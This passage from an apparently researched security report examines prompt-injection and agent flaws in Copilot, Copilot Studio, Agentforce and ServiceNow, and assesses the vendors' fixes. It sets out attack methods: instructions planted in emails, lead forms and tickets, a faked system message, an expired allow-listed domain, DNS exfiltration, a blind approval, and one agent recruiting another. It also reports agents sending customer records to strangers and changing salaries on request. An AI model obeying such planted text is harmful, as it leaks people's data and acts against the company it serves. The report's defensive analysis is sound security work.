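Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products meant to protect companies from such attacks, so it benefits if customers think Microsoft's defences are inadequate. The claim may still be right, but Cato's commercial interest is a reason to check it against what each fix did.

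Microsoft can reasonably argue that its first fix held. It patched every route that researchers reported, and none of the later reports appears to reuse the Teams service from EchoLeak or the unusual way of writing links that got past Copilot's filter. An attacker who copied the 2025 attack in 2026 would presumably have failed. Two of Cato's three routes also relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code, which goes well beyond answering questions. Cato concludes that Copilot's weakness can be used to leak data in more ways as Copilot becomes able to take more kinds of action. If so, Microsoft could close every known channel and still face new reports each year because the product keeps growing.

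The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe the product is. Several security companies now study Copilot, at least one of them using AI agents, so they would find more flaws even if Copilot had stayed the same. Microsoft is also disclosing more flaws. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) describes three further Copilot flaws that Microsoft disclosed on 7 May 2026 after fixing them on its own servers, and connects the disclosure to Microsoft's effort to be more open about flaws in its cloud services. According to the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), one of them arose because Copilot did not properly clean output that another component then used. This sounds like the same kind of problem, but the one-sentence description is not enough to tell.

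Some counts also mix different kinds of failure. VentureBeat treated a serious bug from early 2026 as the second failure of the same kind, after EchoLeak. The bug caused Copilot to ignore the sensitivity labels that companies put on confidential documents, and it affected the UK's National Health Service among others. But no attacker was involved, and a better defence against planted instructions would not have prevented it.

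New features do not explain the leaks through Bing, however, because Bing is much older than Copilot and search engines routinely fetch content from other people's websites. EchoLeak had already shown that an allow-list fails if a service on it will fetch any address, and Microsoft was much better placed than Aim Labs to search the list for other such services. Yet about a year after the EchoLeak fix, Varonis found that Bing could be used to leak data in the same way as Teams, and Cato reported another route through Bing within about ten weeks of the SearchLeak patch.

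Cato may have used a different Bing function from the one Varonis used. Or Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak by repairing the race condition, which would have broken that attack chain but left Bing's behaviour unchanged. In either case, Microsoft fixed the attack that Varonis showed it but not the more general fault that made it possible.

Links that fill in a prompt suggest a similar pattern. Varonis had reported such a link in the consumer product by December 2025, and Copilot's enterprise search still accepted one until June 2026. Microsoft may not have considered these links a flaw by themselves, since filling in a search box is a normal convenience. They become a flaw when the search box belongs to an assistant that can read the user's mail and starts work without the user pressing a key.

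The sandbox is harder to judge. Code inside it reached the outside twice in 2026. Microsoft fixed the ChatMate escape in April, months before Cato reported another route. Cato's report shows that a statement in the documentation was not a reliable guide to what the sandbox would block. It doesn't show that the April fix was incomplete, because the two methods seem to have been different.

There is little evidence that Microsoft has become better at stopping injected instructions, since a disguised email worked in 2025 and again in 2026. It would be unfair to blame Microsoft alone, and the Ars Technica article criticizes the whole industry, arguing that companies that cannot fix the root cause are left building "complicated and ad hoc guardrails" around it. But the leaks above went through routes that the guardrails did not cover, and Microsoft can close those routes without fixing the root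 cause. Of Microsoft's improvements, the optional rule against external email would have helped most against Cato's attacks. If a company had switched it on, Copilot would not have read the ReLeak email, provided that it came from an outside address. But the rule entered public preview only around the time Cato was reporting its findings, and it would not have stopped the SearchLeak link or the ChatMate document.

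So Cato's claim holds up better for the routes that let data out than for prompt injection. Microsoft could have been expected to find out which of its own services would forward data to outsiders, but not to solve prompt injection in a year and a half.

Customers could not have done this themselves. In all of these attacks, including EchoLeak, the computer that finally contacted the attacker's server belonged to Microsoft, whether it was a Teams server, a Bing server, a file-processing service, a sandbox or the machine running a sandbox. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, on the security blog trackr.live, argues that companies should look for leaks where data leaves rather than in the prompt. This is good advice for an agent that a company runs on its own network, but Copilot's data left from Microsoft's network, where the customer cannot look.

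A broader fix than closing one channel at a time would be to bar every Microsoft service from fetching an address supplied by Copilot's output unless the employee or an administrator has approved the destination. If it covered the browser, saved files and code, this rule would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak routes. ChatMate would still have needed a separate fix, because its code had taken control of the machine that would have enforced the rule. The rule would also make Copilot less useful, because it could not show a picture from a supplier's website without asking, and the files it made could not safely include live links to outside pages.

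## What happens when strangers can write to a company's agent through an inbox or web form?

A company may use an agent to answer its customer-service inbox or sort enquiries from a form on its website, and give it tools for looking up customers and sending email. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a stranger could get customer records out of such agents, built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, by writing to them. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot attacks, nearly everything that failed was Microsoft's own design. Customers using Copilot Studio or Agentforce choose who can write to the agent, what it can read and what it can do, so it is harder to say whose mistake a leak was.

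### An agent that answered any email

Microsoft promotes Copilot Studio with examples of agents that businesses have built, including a customer-service agent from the consultancy McKinsey & Co. that was shown on YouTube. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes this agent as dealing with customers on its own and searching the company's knowledge bases and data systems for answers.

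Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica of McKinsey's agent and attacked the replica. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, any email arriving in the replica's inbox started the agent. The replica could read one file, a list of customer support account owners. It also looked up missing customer details in Salesforce before forwarding a request to the right representative. McKinsey's agent was connected to several customer databases for the same purpose.

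Zenity first got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. Another email told it to send back the contents of the file, and within seconds it sent the whole list of about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about a hundred rows at a time. The team then told the agent to use its Salesforce tool, and it replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the company would have had to read, click or approve anything.

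Unlike Copilot in the EchoLeak attack, Zenity's agent started work as soon as an email came in, and its job included sending email. The attacker could also read each reply and use what it revealed to write the next message. Because no employee was using the agent, it wasn't limited by an employee's permissions and could read whatever its builder had connected.

Zenity reports extracting only as many records as one message could hold, though it describes the result as the theft of the company's entire CRM (customer relationship management system, the database of its customers and sales). More emails would presumably have extracted more records. The test also doesn't establish that McKinsey's own agent was vulnerable, since a real deployment may have safeguards that a promotional video leaves out. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) calls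 the report sobering, even though its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity a bounty of $8,000. It didn't explain what it had changed, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a prompt injection classifier that now caught the emails it had reported. Zenity warned that an attacker could still get through by wording the instructions differently.

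Zenity advises customers to list the exact email addresses that can start an agent. That suits an agent that serves colleagues or a few known suppliers, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. Limiting the agent's replies to the sender would not help, because the attacker is the sender. Restricting what the agent can look up would be more useful. If its Salesforce tool had returned only the record matching the sender's address, the attacker Zenity described could not have used it to collect other customers' details.

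### Asking for other people's bookings

An agent can give away records even when nobody has hidden instructions in the material it reads. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), published in December, the security company Tenable built a travel agent in Copilot Studio and gave it a SharePoint file of invented customers and card details. Customers could ask the agent to book a trip, send them a summary or change a reservation. Tenable also wrote instructions restricting what the agent should do. The attacker in this test was a customer typing requests, so any injection was direct.

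When the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, it refused to say. They rephrased the question as a new set of instructions, and it listed every one. They had tried to limit customers to one reservation at a time by giving the agent a SharePoint action that fetches a single item rather than several. But when they asked about three reservation numbers in an ordinary question, without trying to trick the model, the agent ran the action three times and returned all three bookings in one message, including the card details.

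The SharePoint action limited how many records the agent could fetch in one call, but nothing checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking. A conventional booking website makes that check on its server once the customer has logged in, however the customer words the request. In Tenable's agent, customers could see each other's bookings unless the model refused to show them.

The agent also needed permission to update reservations, since customers change their dates and add guests. That permission covered every field, including the price. The researchers told the agent to change a price of $1,000 to $0, and it did, which made it a confused deputy. Looking for Willison's lethal trifecta would not have revealed this problem, because the attacker stole no data.

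Because Tenable designed the agent itself, the experiment shows that a builder could easily make these mistakes, but not how many companies have made them. Tenable also sells a product for finding such weaknesses. Still, it makes a fair point that because Copilot Studio requires no programming, an employee who has never had to think about access checks can connect an agent to customer records. Tenable recommends splitting up data stores so that an agent sees only what it needs, and limiting which fields it can change. Both measures would work no matter what someone persuaded the model to do.

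### ShareLeak: instructions in a comment box

In November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix for Zenity's attack, the start-up Capsule Security found a flaw, which it named ShareLeak, that let a stranger take over a Copilot Studio agent through a form. diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a repost of a VentureBeat article, reports that the agent processed submissions from a public SharePoint form and that the attacker typed instructions into the form's comment field.

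Copilot Studio added the comment directly to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. Developers usually put an agent's standing instructions in a system message, which is labeled so that the model can give it priority over what users write. Capsule's comment imitated a system message, and the model followed it instead of its original instructions. The agent then looked up customer data in the connected SharePoint lists and emailed it through Outlook to an address the attacker controlled.

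Cleaning the input would have helped against this version of the attack, because a program can remove text that imitates a label. It would do little against a comment that reads like an ordinary business request, as the EchoLeak email did. In Capsule's test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still emailed the data out. VentureBeat doesn't explain why the warning didn't stop it.

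Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December 2025 and patched it on 15 January 2026. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the CVE record appeared a week after the patch. The record gives a CVSS score of 7.5 and indicates that an attacker didn't need an account or any action by a user. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment, which lists the flaw as critical and not exploited.

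Accounts differ on whether the patch worked. According to VentureBeat's headline, Microsoft patched the flaw and the data got out anyway, which could suggest that Capsule defeated the patch. Claw Times (2026) explicitly reports that a "four-month-old patch" did not fully prevent data theft.

The VentureBeat article doesn't support this reading. The phrase "was exfiltrated anyway" appears in a passage about Microsoft's safety mechanisms, which had flagged the request during Capsule's testing. The article also advises companies to look for signs of an attack between 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, and 15 January, when Microsoft patched it. That end date would be odd if the attack still worked in April. Claw Times relies on VentureBeat for its account of the test and gives no date for a later one. It also gets the age of the patch wrong, which was only three months.

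The data therefore most likely left before the patch, although neither article dates the test. There is no good evidence that ShareLeak worked after 15 January. But companies that follow VentureBeat's advice should start their search earlier than 24 November, because the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it.

### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the allow-list

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves the entries in its CRM as sales leads. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees among the people who might fill one in. The form includes a free-text Description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives its limit as 42,000 characters, far more than an enquiry needs.

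Noma Security, another company that sells protection for AI agents, hid instructions in that field. It named the attack ForcedLeak and made it public in September 2025, with a CVSS score of 9.4. The hidden instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce a routine question about the new lead (The Hacker News, 2025). Agentforce then followed both the employee's request and the hidden instructions, searching the CRM for information on leads and putting the results in the address of an image.

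Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image. But one of the domains on the policy's allow-list had expired, and Noma registered it for about $5. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the team then ran a server that recorded all incoming requests and extracted the data from each one.

The browser checked the image's domain against the allow-list and found a match. The list contains only names, so this check doesn't show whether a domain still belongs to the organisation the vendor meant to approve. The EchoLeak attacker needed a Microsoft service to relay the data, but here the attacker owned the approved domain. A vendor can prevent this by keeping its registrations up to date and removing unused names from the list, which is easier than searching every approved service for one that forwards requests.

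Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, calls it a classic case of the trifecta, with an image as the route for sending data out. He explains that Salesforce first corrected the allow-list and then added another control. That control, Trusted URLs Enforcement, took effect on 8 September for Agentforce and Einstein, Salesforce's family of AI features. It acts on the agent's output before the browser's policy applies, and keeps the agent from producing or calling web addresses that are not on an approved list.

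The control could disrupt agents that legitimately link elsewhere. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* advised customers to follow Salesforce's instructions promptly to avoid this, and to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. A planted lead can sit in the CRM for months without effect until an employee asks the agent about it.

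In June 2026, Zenity reported to Salesforce a way around Trusted URLs. Zenity published the attack as SalesBleed on 24 September, and Infosecurity Magazine covered it in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. This attack also began with a Web-to-Lead form. Zenity used planted text to request company names and deal sizes, and says it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

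SalesBleed sent the data out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a web address. Whoever controls a domain can arrange to see the look-ups for names within it, so an attacker who gets stolen data included in such a name can receive it from the look-up alone, even if no page or image ever loads. Salesforce's filter should have removed the attacker's address from the agent's output before any look-up. The weakness seems to have been similar to the gap in Copilot's link filter. Salesforce finished repairing its filter on 18 August.

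### PipeLeak: the same form, but by email

In April 2026, Capsule published ShareLeak together with PipeLeak, an attack that extracted data from Agentforce. The attacker again needed no account and planted instructions in a public lead form. CSO Online reports that the instructions took effect when an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent then retrieved CRM records in bulk and emailed them to the attacker, using an action the company had given it. Trusted URLs did not cover this route because it involved no outside web address. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE nor an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published it.

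VentureBeat reports that the employee saw no sign that data had left. Capsule also found no limit on how much the agent would send. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM". VentureBeat doesn't say how many records Capsule's test system held, so it is unclear how much data the team tested this with. But an email can carry more data than an image address, because browsers and servers limit the length of web addresses.

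### Why an authorised email gets through

Zenity's agent, the ShareLeak agent and the PipeLeak agent all leaked data by email. The controls that vendors had strengthened after earlier attacks look for web addresses that should not be there in answers, links and browser requests. An agent sends email through the company's own mail service, so, as with EchoLeak's requests to Teams, the traffic would look normal to anyone monitoring the network. The attacker's address appears only as the recipient, and a customer-service agent constantly writes to unfamiliar recipients.

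Many companies also run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing data for sensitive information and can block it. In Capsule's ShareLeak test, DLP did not react. According to VentureBeat, this was because the email went through a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised. The company had approved the action, the account had the right to use it, and the agent called it in the normal way, as it would to confirm a customer's order. But a stranger had chosen the recipient and the contents, and a check on whether the agent may use Outlook doesn't cover either.

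An employee with the same access could also email the customer list to a stranger. Companies accept that risk partly because an employee would usually refuse and would have to answer for agreeing, but an agent offers neither protection. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that companies clone employees' accounts for their agents, which then use far more of the permissions than a person would.

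One remedy is an allow-list of email recipients. VentureBeat suggests that companies using Copilot Studio restrict outgoing email to their own domains. This would block the ShareLeak route, whatever the model did, for an agent that only needs to tell colleagues about new form entries. It would not work for an agent that has to answer customers.

An agent's builder could instead have ordinary software take the recipient's address from the customer's record, so that the model never chooses it. But people who fill in a lead form supply their own email address, so an attacker could enter theirs and become the correct recipient. For agents that write to the public, controlling what the agent can look up is therefore more important than controlling where it sends email. An agent that could read only the lead it was processing would have had little to send PipeLeak's attacker beyond what the attacker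 had typed.

With such a limit, a sales agent cannot see other records, so it cannot tell whether a new lead comes from an existing customer or which colleague already deals with that company. Answering those questions is part of the reason for connecting it to the CRM.

Capsule sells a different remedy, software that checks whether each tool action makes sense in context before the agent carries it out. The company launched on the day it published its ShareLeak and PipeLeak reports, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026), so the reports also served as advertising. Checking actions makes sense, since an email that discloses the customer database is easier to recognise as wrong than the innocent-looking comment that prompted it. However, Capsule uses small language models to judge the actions, and these can make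 mistakes.

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, makes this objection in VentureBeat. He argues that software cannot always infer what an agent intends, and that security teams should watch what agents do. CrowdStrike sells software for that, so both sides of the argument have a commercial interest. His approach is also hard to apply to these attacks, because a record of the agent's actions would show it reading customer records and sending an email, as it does on a normal day. Someone would still have to decide which emails it should not have sent.

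### Whose fault was PipeLeak?

Salesforce said PipeLeak depended on how the customer had configured the agent, and it recommended human confirmation as a safeguard. This is partly fair, since PipeLeak worked only where a company had let an agent process leads from the public, access other customers' records and send email without human approval. Tenable's travel agent shows how much harm a builder's choices can do even when the platform works as its maker intended.

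Salesforce, not the customer, controls how Agentforce presents a stranger's form entry to the model, and it had known since Noma's report in July 2025 that the model might follow instructions in a lead. ForcedLeak also required a customer to use Web-to-Lead and have an agent read the results, but Salesforce responded by changing its own platform. Microsoft likewise patched Copilot Studio in response to the very similar ShareLeak rather than relying on customers to change their settings. Reading leads, searching the CRM and sending email are also ordinary tasks for a sales agent, so a company could end up with the vulnerable configuration without being careless.

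According to Claw Times, a Salesforce spokesperson said after VentureBeat's article appeared that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for human confirmation by default before taking email-based actions. The new default weakens the argument that the problem was one of configuration, because it suggests that customers had been exposed unless they found and switched on the safer setting.

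It is unclear from Salesforce's statement whether PipeLeak still worked on custom topics. In Agentforce, a topic describes one kind of job and includes the instructions and actions for it. Customers can write their own topics as well as use Salesforce's standard ones. "The specific scenario described" could mean only the set-up that Capsule tested, or every agent that reads leads. If Salesforce attached the new default to the email actions themselves, it should cover custom topics too. But administrators can presumably turn the default off, and it is also unclear whether the change reached agents that customers had already built. A company whose own topics read public leads and send email should check the confirmation setting on each one.

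## What do ServiceNow's reports show about identity, default settings and agents that call other agents?

Most of the attacks described so far worked because a model followed text that a stranger had written. ServiceNow, whose software companies use for help desks and other internal services, had a different problem in October 2025. An outsider could pose as an administrator and give orders to its AI agents. In November, the researcher who had found that flaw reported that a help-desk ticket could also make one ServiceNow agent call on another to do an attacker's work. ServiceNow replied that its agents were behaving as intended. In August 2026 it published three flaws in its "AI Platform", all with the maximum severity score, although its descriptions do not mention agents.

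### An administrator's email address was enough

Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, a company that sells security for cloud software, found the October flaw (CVE-2025-12420) and named it BodySnatcher. ServiceNow says, in a description reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), that someone could impersonate another user without logging in and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3, the same score Microsoft gave EchoLeak, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

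The weakness was in how ServiceNow identifies people who message it from other chat apps. Virtual Agent, its older chatbot, handles requests such as resetting a password or filing a ticket by running a fixed workflow, called a topic. Companies connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow first checks that a message comes from an approved chat service, using a secret that works like a password. It then has to identify the employee who wrote the message, which it can do by automatically matching the person in the chat app to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow calls this auto-linking.

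When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added connections of this kind so that other companies' agents could communicate with its own. AppOmni found both checks weak. ServiceNow had given every customer the same unchanging secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where the connections were active. Once a message carried the secret, ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof of the sender's identity, with no second login step.

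AppOmni rates the risk from impersonation alone as "relatively minimal". Costello could, for example, send a human support worker a message that seemed to come from the administrator and asked for a new account. But he could not see any reply, because ServiceNow sent replies to an address fixed in advance.

The flaw became serious because of AI agents. Costello found that the same connection could start the internal workflow that ServiceNow uses to launch them. An agent only had to be active, and the user only had to have the right permissions. Costello was using the administrator's. The agent did not have to be deployed to a chat channel with Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, switched on, as was generally believed. He could therefore reach agents that a company had never released to its staff.

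One such agent, the Record Management AI agent, came with the product as an example and had the same identifier at every customer. It could create records in any table of the database, including those that store user accounts and administrator rights. Costello posed as the administrator and told the agent to create an account and give it administrator rights. He then reset the new account's password in the ordinary way and logged in with full access. He argues that requiring everyone to log in through the company's own sign-on system would not have been a reliable defence, because an attacker could have told the agent to change that setting too.

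A Virtual Agent topic can do only what its developer laid out, but the agent accepted a goal in plain language and worked out the steps. This also helped an attacker who could not see the replies. Making the new account an administrator required the identifier ServiceNow had given it. Costello never saw that identifier, but the agent that had just created the account had it.

Human confirmation was switched on for this tool but didn't stop the attack. Before creating each record, the agent asked for approval from the person in the conversation, who was Costello, acting as the attacker. He couldn't see the question, so he waited a few seconds until the agent would have asked it, then sent his approval. A confirmation step protects a company only if the platform verifies the identity of the person approving.

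In BodySnatcher, the model followed instructions from the person ServiceNow had identified as its user. This was not indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hid nothing in a document. A model that never confused instructions with data would still have created the account.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the shared secret and removing the Record Management agent. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, but that meant changing how Copilot handles links, which is a much harder repair. ServiceNow emailed its customers on the day of the fix, and MITRE published the public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), on 12 January. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow repaired most of the installations it hosts and gave patches to customers who run the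 software on their own servers. The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes", because a customer may have built a connection or an agent with the same weaknesses. He recommends a second login step wherever ServiceNow links outside accounts, a review before any new agent goes live, and a regular search for unused agents. ServiceNow's management tool can list agents idle for more than 90 days. Unused agents are a risk because, as BodySnatcher showed, an agent can be open to abuse as long as it is active, even if no employee has ever been able to talk to it.

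### A ticket that recruited a second agent

Costello didn't need to impersonate anyone in his other research, which AppOmni published in November 2025. He deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads, categorises and summarises IT tickets. The other was the Record Management agent again, which he describes in this post as able to read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

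Costello used the ordinary account to file a ticket with instructions planted in its description. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the agent followed the instructions. It had no tool for changing records, so ServiceNow's software brought in the Record Management agent, which did. That agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

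AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the attacker's text sits in a stored record until someone with more access runs an agent on it. It is a form of indirect prompt injection. The earlier ForcedLeak attack worked in much the same way, but used a sales lead instead of a ticket. Costello showed that the injection could also pass from one agent to another.

Both agents in Costello's test had the administrator's rights, because a Now Assist agent runs as its caller by default. The recruited agent added a tool, not extra rights, so the description in TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* of low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones is easy to misread. A security team that examined only the first agent would have concluded that it could do little harm, since it just read and summarised tickets. To judge the risk, the team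 would have had to consider the tools of every agent the first one could call.

ServiceNow's access rules worked as written. They allowed the administrator to read the confidential ticket and edit the ordinary user's, and each step ran in the administrator's name. The platform never took into account that the request had come from someone who could do neither. The rule David C endorses, which ties an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, would have stopped the attack. But help desks act on tickets written by people with fewer rights than the staff who answer them, so under that rule their agents could do very little of the work.

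The stolen text also never left ServiceNow. The attacker received it through a ticket, so an allow-list of web addresses, a browser policy or a limit on email recipients would not have stopped the theft. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, to email out the contents of records. The attacker needed an account that could file tickets, which at many companies presumably means any employee or anyone who has stolen an employee's password.

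### Which settings made the recruitment possible

The feature behind this, which ServiceNow calls "agent discovery", lets an agent that cannot finish a task hand part of it to another agent, without anyone designing a workflow to connect them. Three conditions have to hold, and AppOmni found that ServiceNow's defaults met them all. The language model has to support discovery, as did both models a customer could choose, ServiceNow's own and one from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow put all agents deployed to the same chat assistant in one team. Each agent also has to be "discoverable", which was the default for any agent a customer published.

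Costello writes that agents are often grouped into teams without users realising it, and that most administrators don't know about the two background components that pass tasks between agents. A company could therefore publish a harmless summarising agent and a powerful record-keeping agent for separate purposes and never learn that it had connected them.

The attack also requires the agents' tools to run autonomously, meaning without human confirmation. ServiceNow has a setting that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is, but it is off by default. The tool that Costello used in BodySnatcher also asked for approval by default. The number of companies exposed therefore depends on how many let their agents change records unsupervised, and AppOmni gives no figure.

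AppOmni's main advice is to require supervision for any tool that changes records or sends email. Confirmation would be more effective here than in BodySnatcher, because the agent would be asking the real administrator. An administrator who had asked for a summary of one ticket would have a good chance of noticing a request to edit it with text from another, if she read the dialog. Costello also recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with only the tools its task requires. He acknowledges that an attack could still succeed within a team, but it could use only that team's tools. AppOmni also sells AgentGuard, a product that monitors whether agents stray from their original task.

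ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation to explain the settings but left the defaults in place. A later product, AI Passport, comes closer to addressing the problem he described. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) described it as a signed credential that sets out what each agent may do, with permissions that narrow when one agent delegates work to another.

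### The maximum-severity flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, ServiceNow published four CVEs. SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* reports that three have a CVSS score of 10. According to Techzine, ServiceNow found all four through its own research and reports from outside researchers, and fixed them separately.

CVE-2026-18885, found by Adam Kues of the security firm Assetnote, was in an interface through which programs request data. In MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API* (2026), ServiceNow says the flaw could let someone who had not logged in run their own code on the platform and read or change a customer's data. Kues's colleague Kevin Gervot found CVE-2026-18886 in a component that processes uploaded images. In MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation via System Configuration Image Upload Processor*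 (2026), ServiceNow classifies it as an access control failure that could let an outsider create or alter data and so gain higher privileges. SecurityWeek's headline counts it as code injection, which doesn't match ServiceNow's entry.

The remaining flaw with a score of 10 was an SQL injection that could let an outsider run commands on the database beneath a customer's installation, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-74820* (2026). David C gives SQL injection as an example of a problem that programmers know how to solve, yet here it received the maximum severity score in a platform for AI agents. The fourth CVE, rated high, was a sandbox escape.

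ServiceNow's descriptions of the three critical flaws mention no agent, model or prompt. The flaws seem related to AI mainly because the affected product is called the ServiceNow AI Platform. Techzine explains that ServiceNow builds its agents on this layer, so anyone who controlled it would presumably control the agents too. But an attacker would hardly need the agents, because these flaws gave outsiders a way to change data directly, without using an agent to write to the database as BodySnatcher's attacker did.

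Agents might still have added to the damage outside ServiceNow. The CVSS scores for the two flaws Assetnote found are based on serious potential harm to other systems as well as to the platform. If a company's agents have logins for its other software, an attacker who controls the platform might be able to use them. ServiceNow has not said whether that was possible.

ServiceNow knew of no exploitation when it published the flaws, and as of 25 November OffSeq (2026), a service that tracks vulnerabilities, had no evidence that CVE-2026-18885 had been exploited. Other flaws of the ordinary kind came before and after. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) noted reports in July that attackers were exploiting a separate critical flaw. Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026) covers five more that ServiceNow published in September,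 two of which an attacker could exploit without logging in.

### Agent flaws, or ordinary flaws that agents make worse?

One way to judge how much a flaw's danger depends on agents is to imagine the same flaw in a product without them. The August flaws would be just as dangerous. BodySnatcher would only let an attacker send misleading messages to support staff. Second-order injection would not work, because the planted text would just be an odd paragraph in a ticket.

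Costello wrote in the January post that "AI agents significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws." ServiceNow describes BodySnatcher much like a traditional flaw, mentioning only that one user could impersonate another. The CVE record assigns it to a general category, execution with unnecessary privileges, that applies to any software.

In BodySnatcher, AI agents amplified the damage that impersonation could do, and ServiceNow's work to introduce them had also created the way to impersonate people. The connections with the shared secret came with the Now Assist AI Agents application, and ServiceNow built them so that agents could talk to one another. ServiceNow also shipped a very powerful example agent to every customer who installed the application.

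AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then. The company sells protection for ServiceNow customers, so it has a reason to make strong claims, but a comparison with EchoLeak partly supports this one. EchoLeak exposed whatever one employee's Copilot had in its context, while BodySnatcher offered full control of a company's ServiceNow installation, and the attacker didn't have to wait for an employee to ask a suitable question. The "AI-driven" label is doubtful because no one tricked the model.

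How a flaw is classified affects what repair a company can expect. ServiceNow could fix BodySnatcher by changing a secret, and a stricter identity check would prevent similar flaws. Second-order injection has no equivalent repair, so customers can only limit what their agents can do after following a planted instruction.

*ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that staff in a 2025 internal security test talked one of ServiceNow's own agents, built for routine HR requests, into changing employees' salaries, according to Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer. Cross presents this as a gap in permissions rather than a failure of the model. That view is more useful, because an agent that could only read salaries could not have changed them, whatever anyone told it. Still, the permission was dangerous only because the model could be persuaded to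 misuse it. A company would not normally expect an HR clerk with the same access to raise a colleague's pay on request.

### Can a documented default be a vulnerability?

Costello and ServiceNow agree about what agent discovery does. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that his finding "isn't a bug in the AI" and that the agents' behaviour followed from default options. He called it alarming for that reason, while ServiceNow saw it as a reason to change its documentation.

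ServiceNow has a case for not calling agent discovery a vulnerability, since most business software has many settings that an attacker could exploit. Customers may want discovery because it lets agents find each other without an administrator connecting them one by one. They can separate their agents into teams or require confirmation, and the documentation now explains how. The attack also needed tools that ran unsupervised, a setting that at least some customers would have had to choose.

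A vendor's default settings apply to every customer who doesn't change them. An administrator who doesn't know that ServiceNow has put two agents in the same team by default has not accepted the risk of their working together. Updated documentation helps the people who read it, who are probably setting up something new, but it does little for a company that published its agents months earlier. After BodySnatcher, by contrast, ServiceNow wrote to its customers.

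Microsoft judges injections in its own products by whether they have a security impact, and that test would also give a different result. Costello's injection had such an impact because it let a user read a ticket that ServiceNow's access rules had closed to that user. The documentation describes how that can happen, but the access rule was still broken. By that reasoning the default was a flaw, though it exposed only companies whose agents could change records unsupervised. Salesforce reached a similar result in practice when it changed its default for email after PipeLeak.

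The same argument came up again a year later over a feature that predates agents. On 30 November 2026 Varonis, the company behind SearchLeak, reported that ServiceNow users with limited roles could take over an administrator's session. HeadTopics' *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性* (2026) describes two routes. In one, a help desk member who may edit ticket templates puts a script in a template, and it runs in the session of whoever uses the template next. In the other, someone with a role for managing Now Assist attaches a script to a button, perhaps with a label such as "Generate AI Summary". Clicking the button gives the attacker the user's session with no visible sign. The logs then record the attacker's actions as the victim's.

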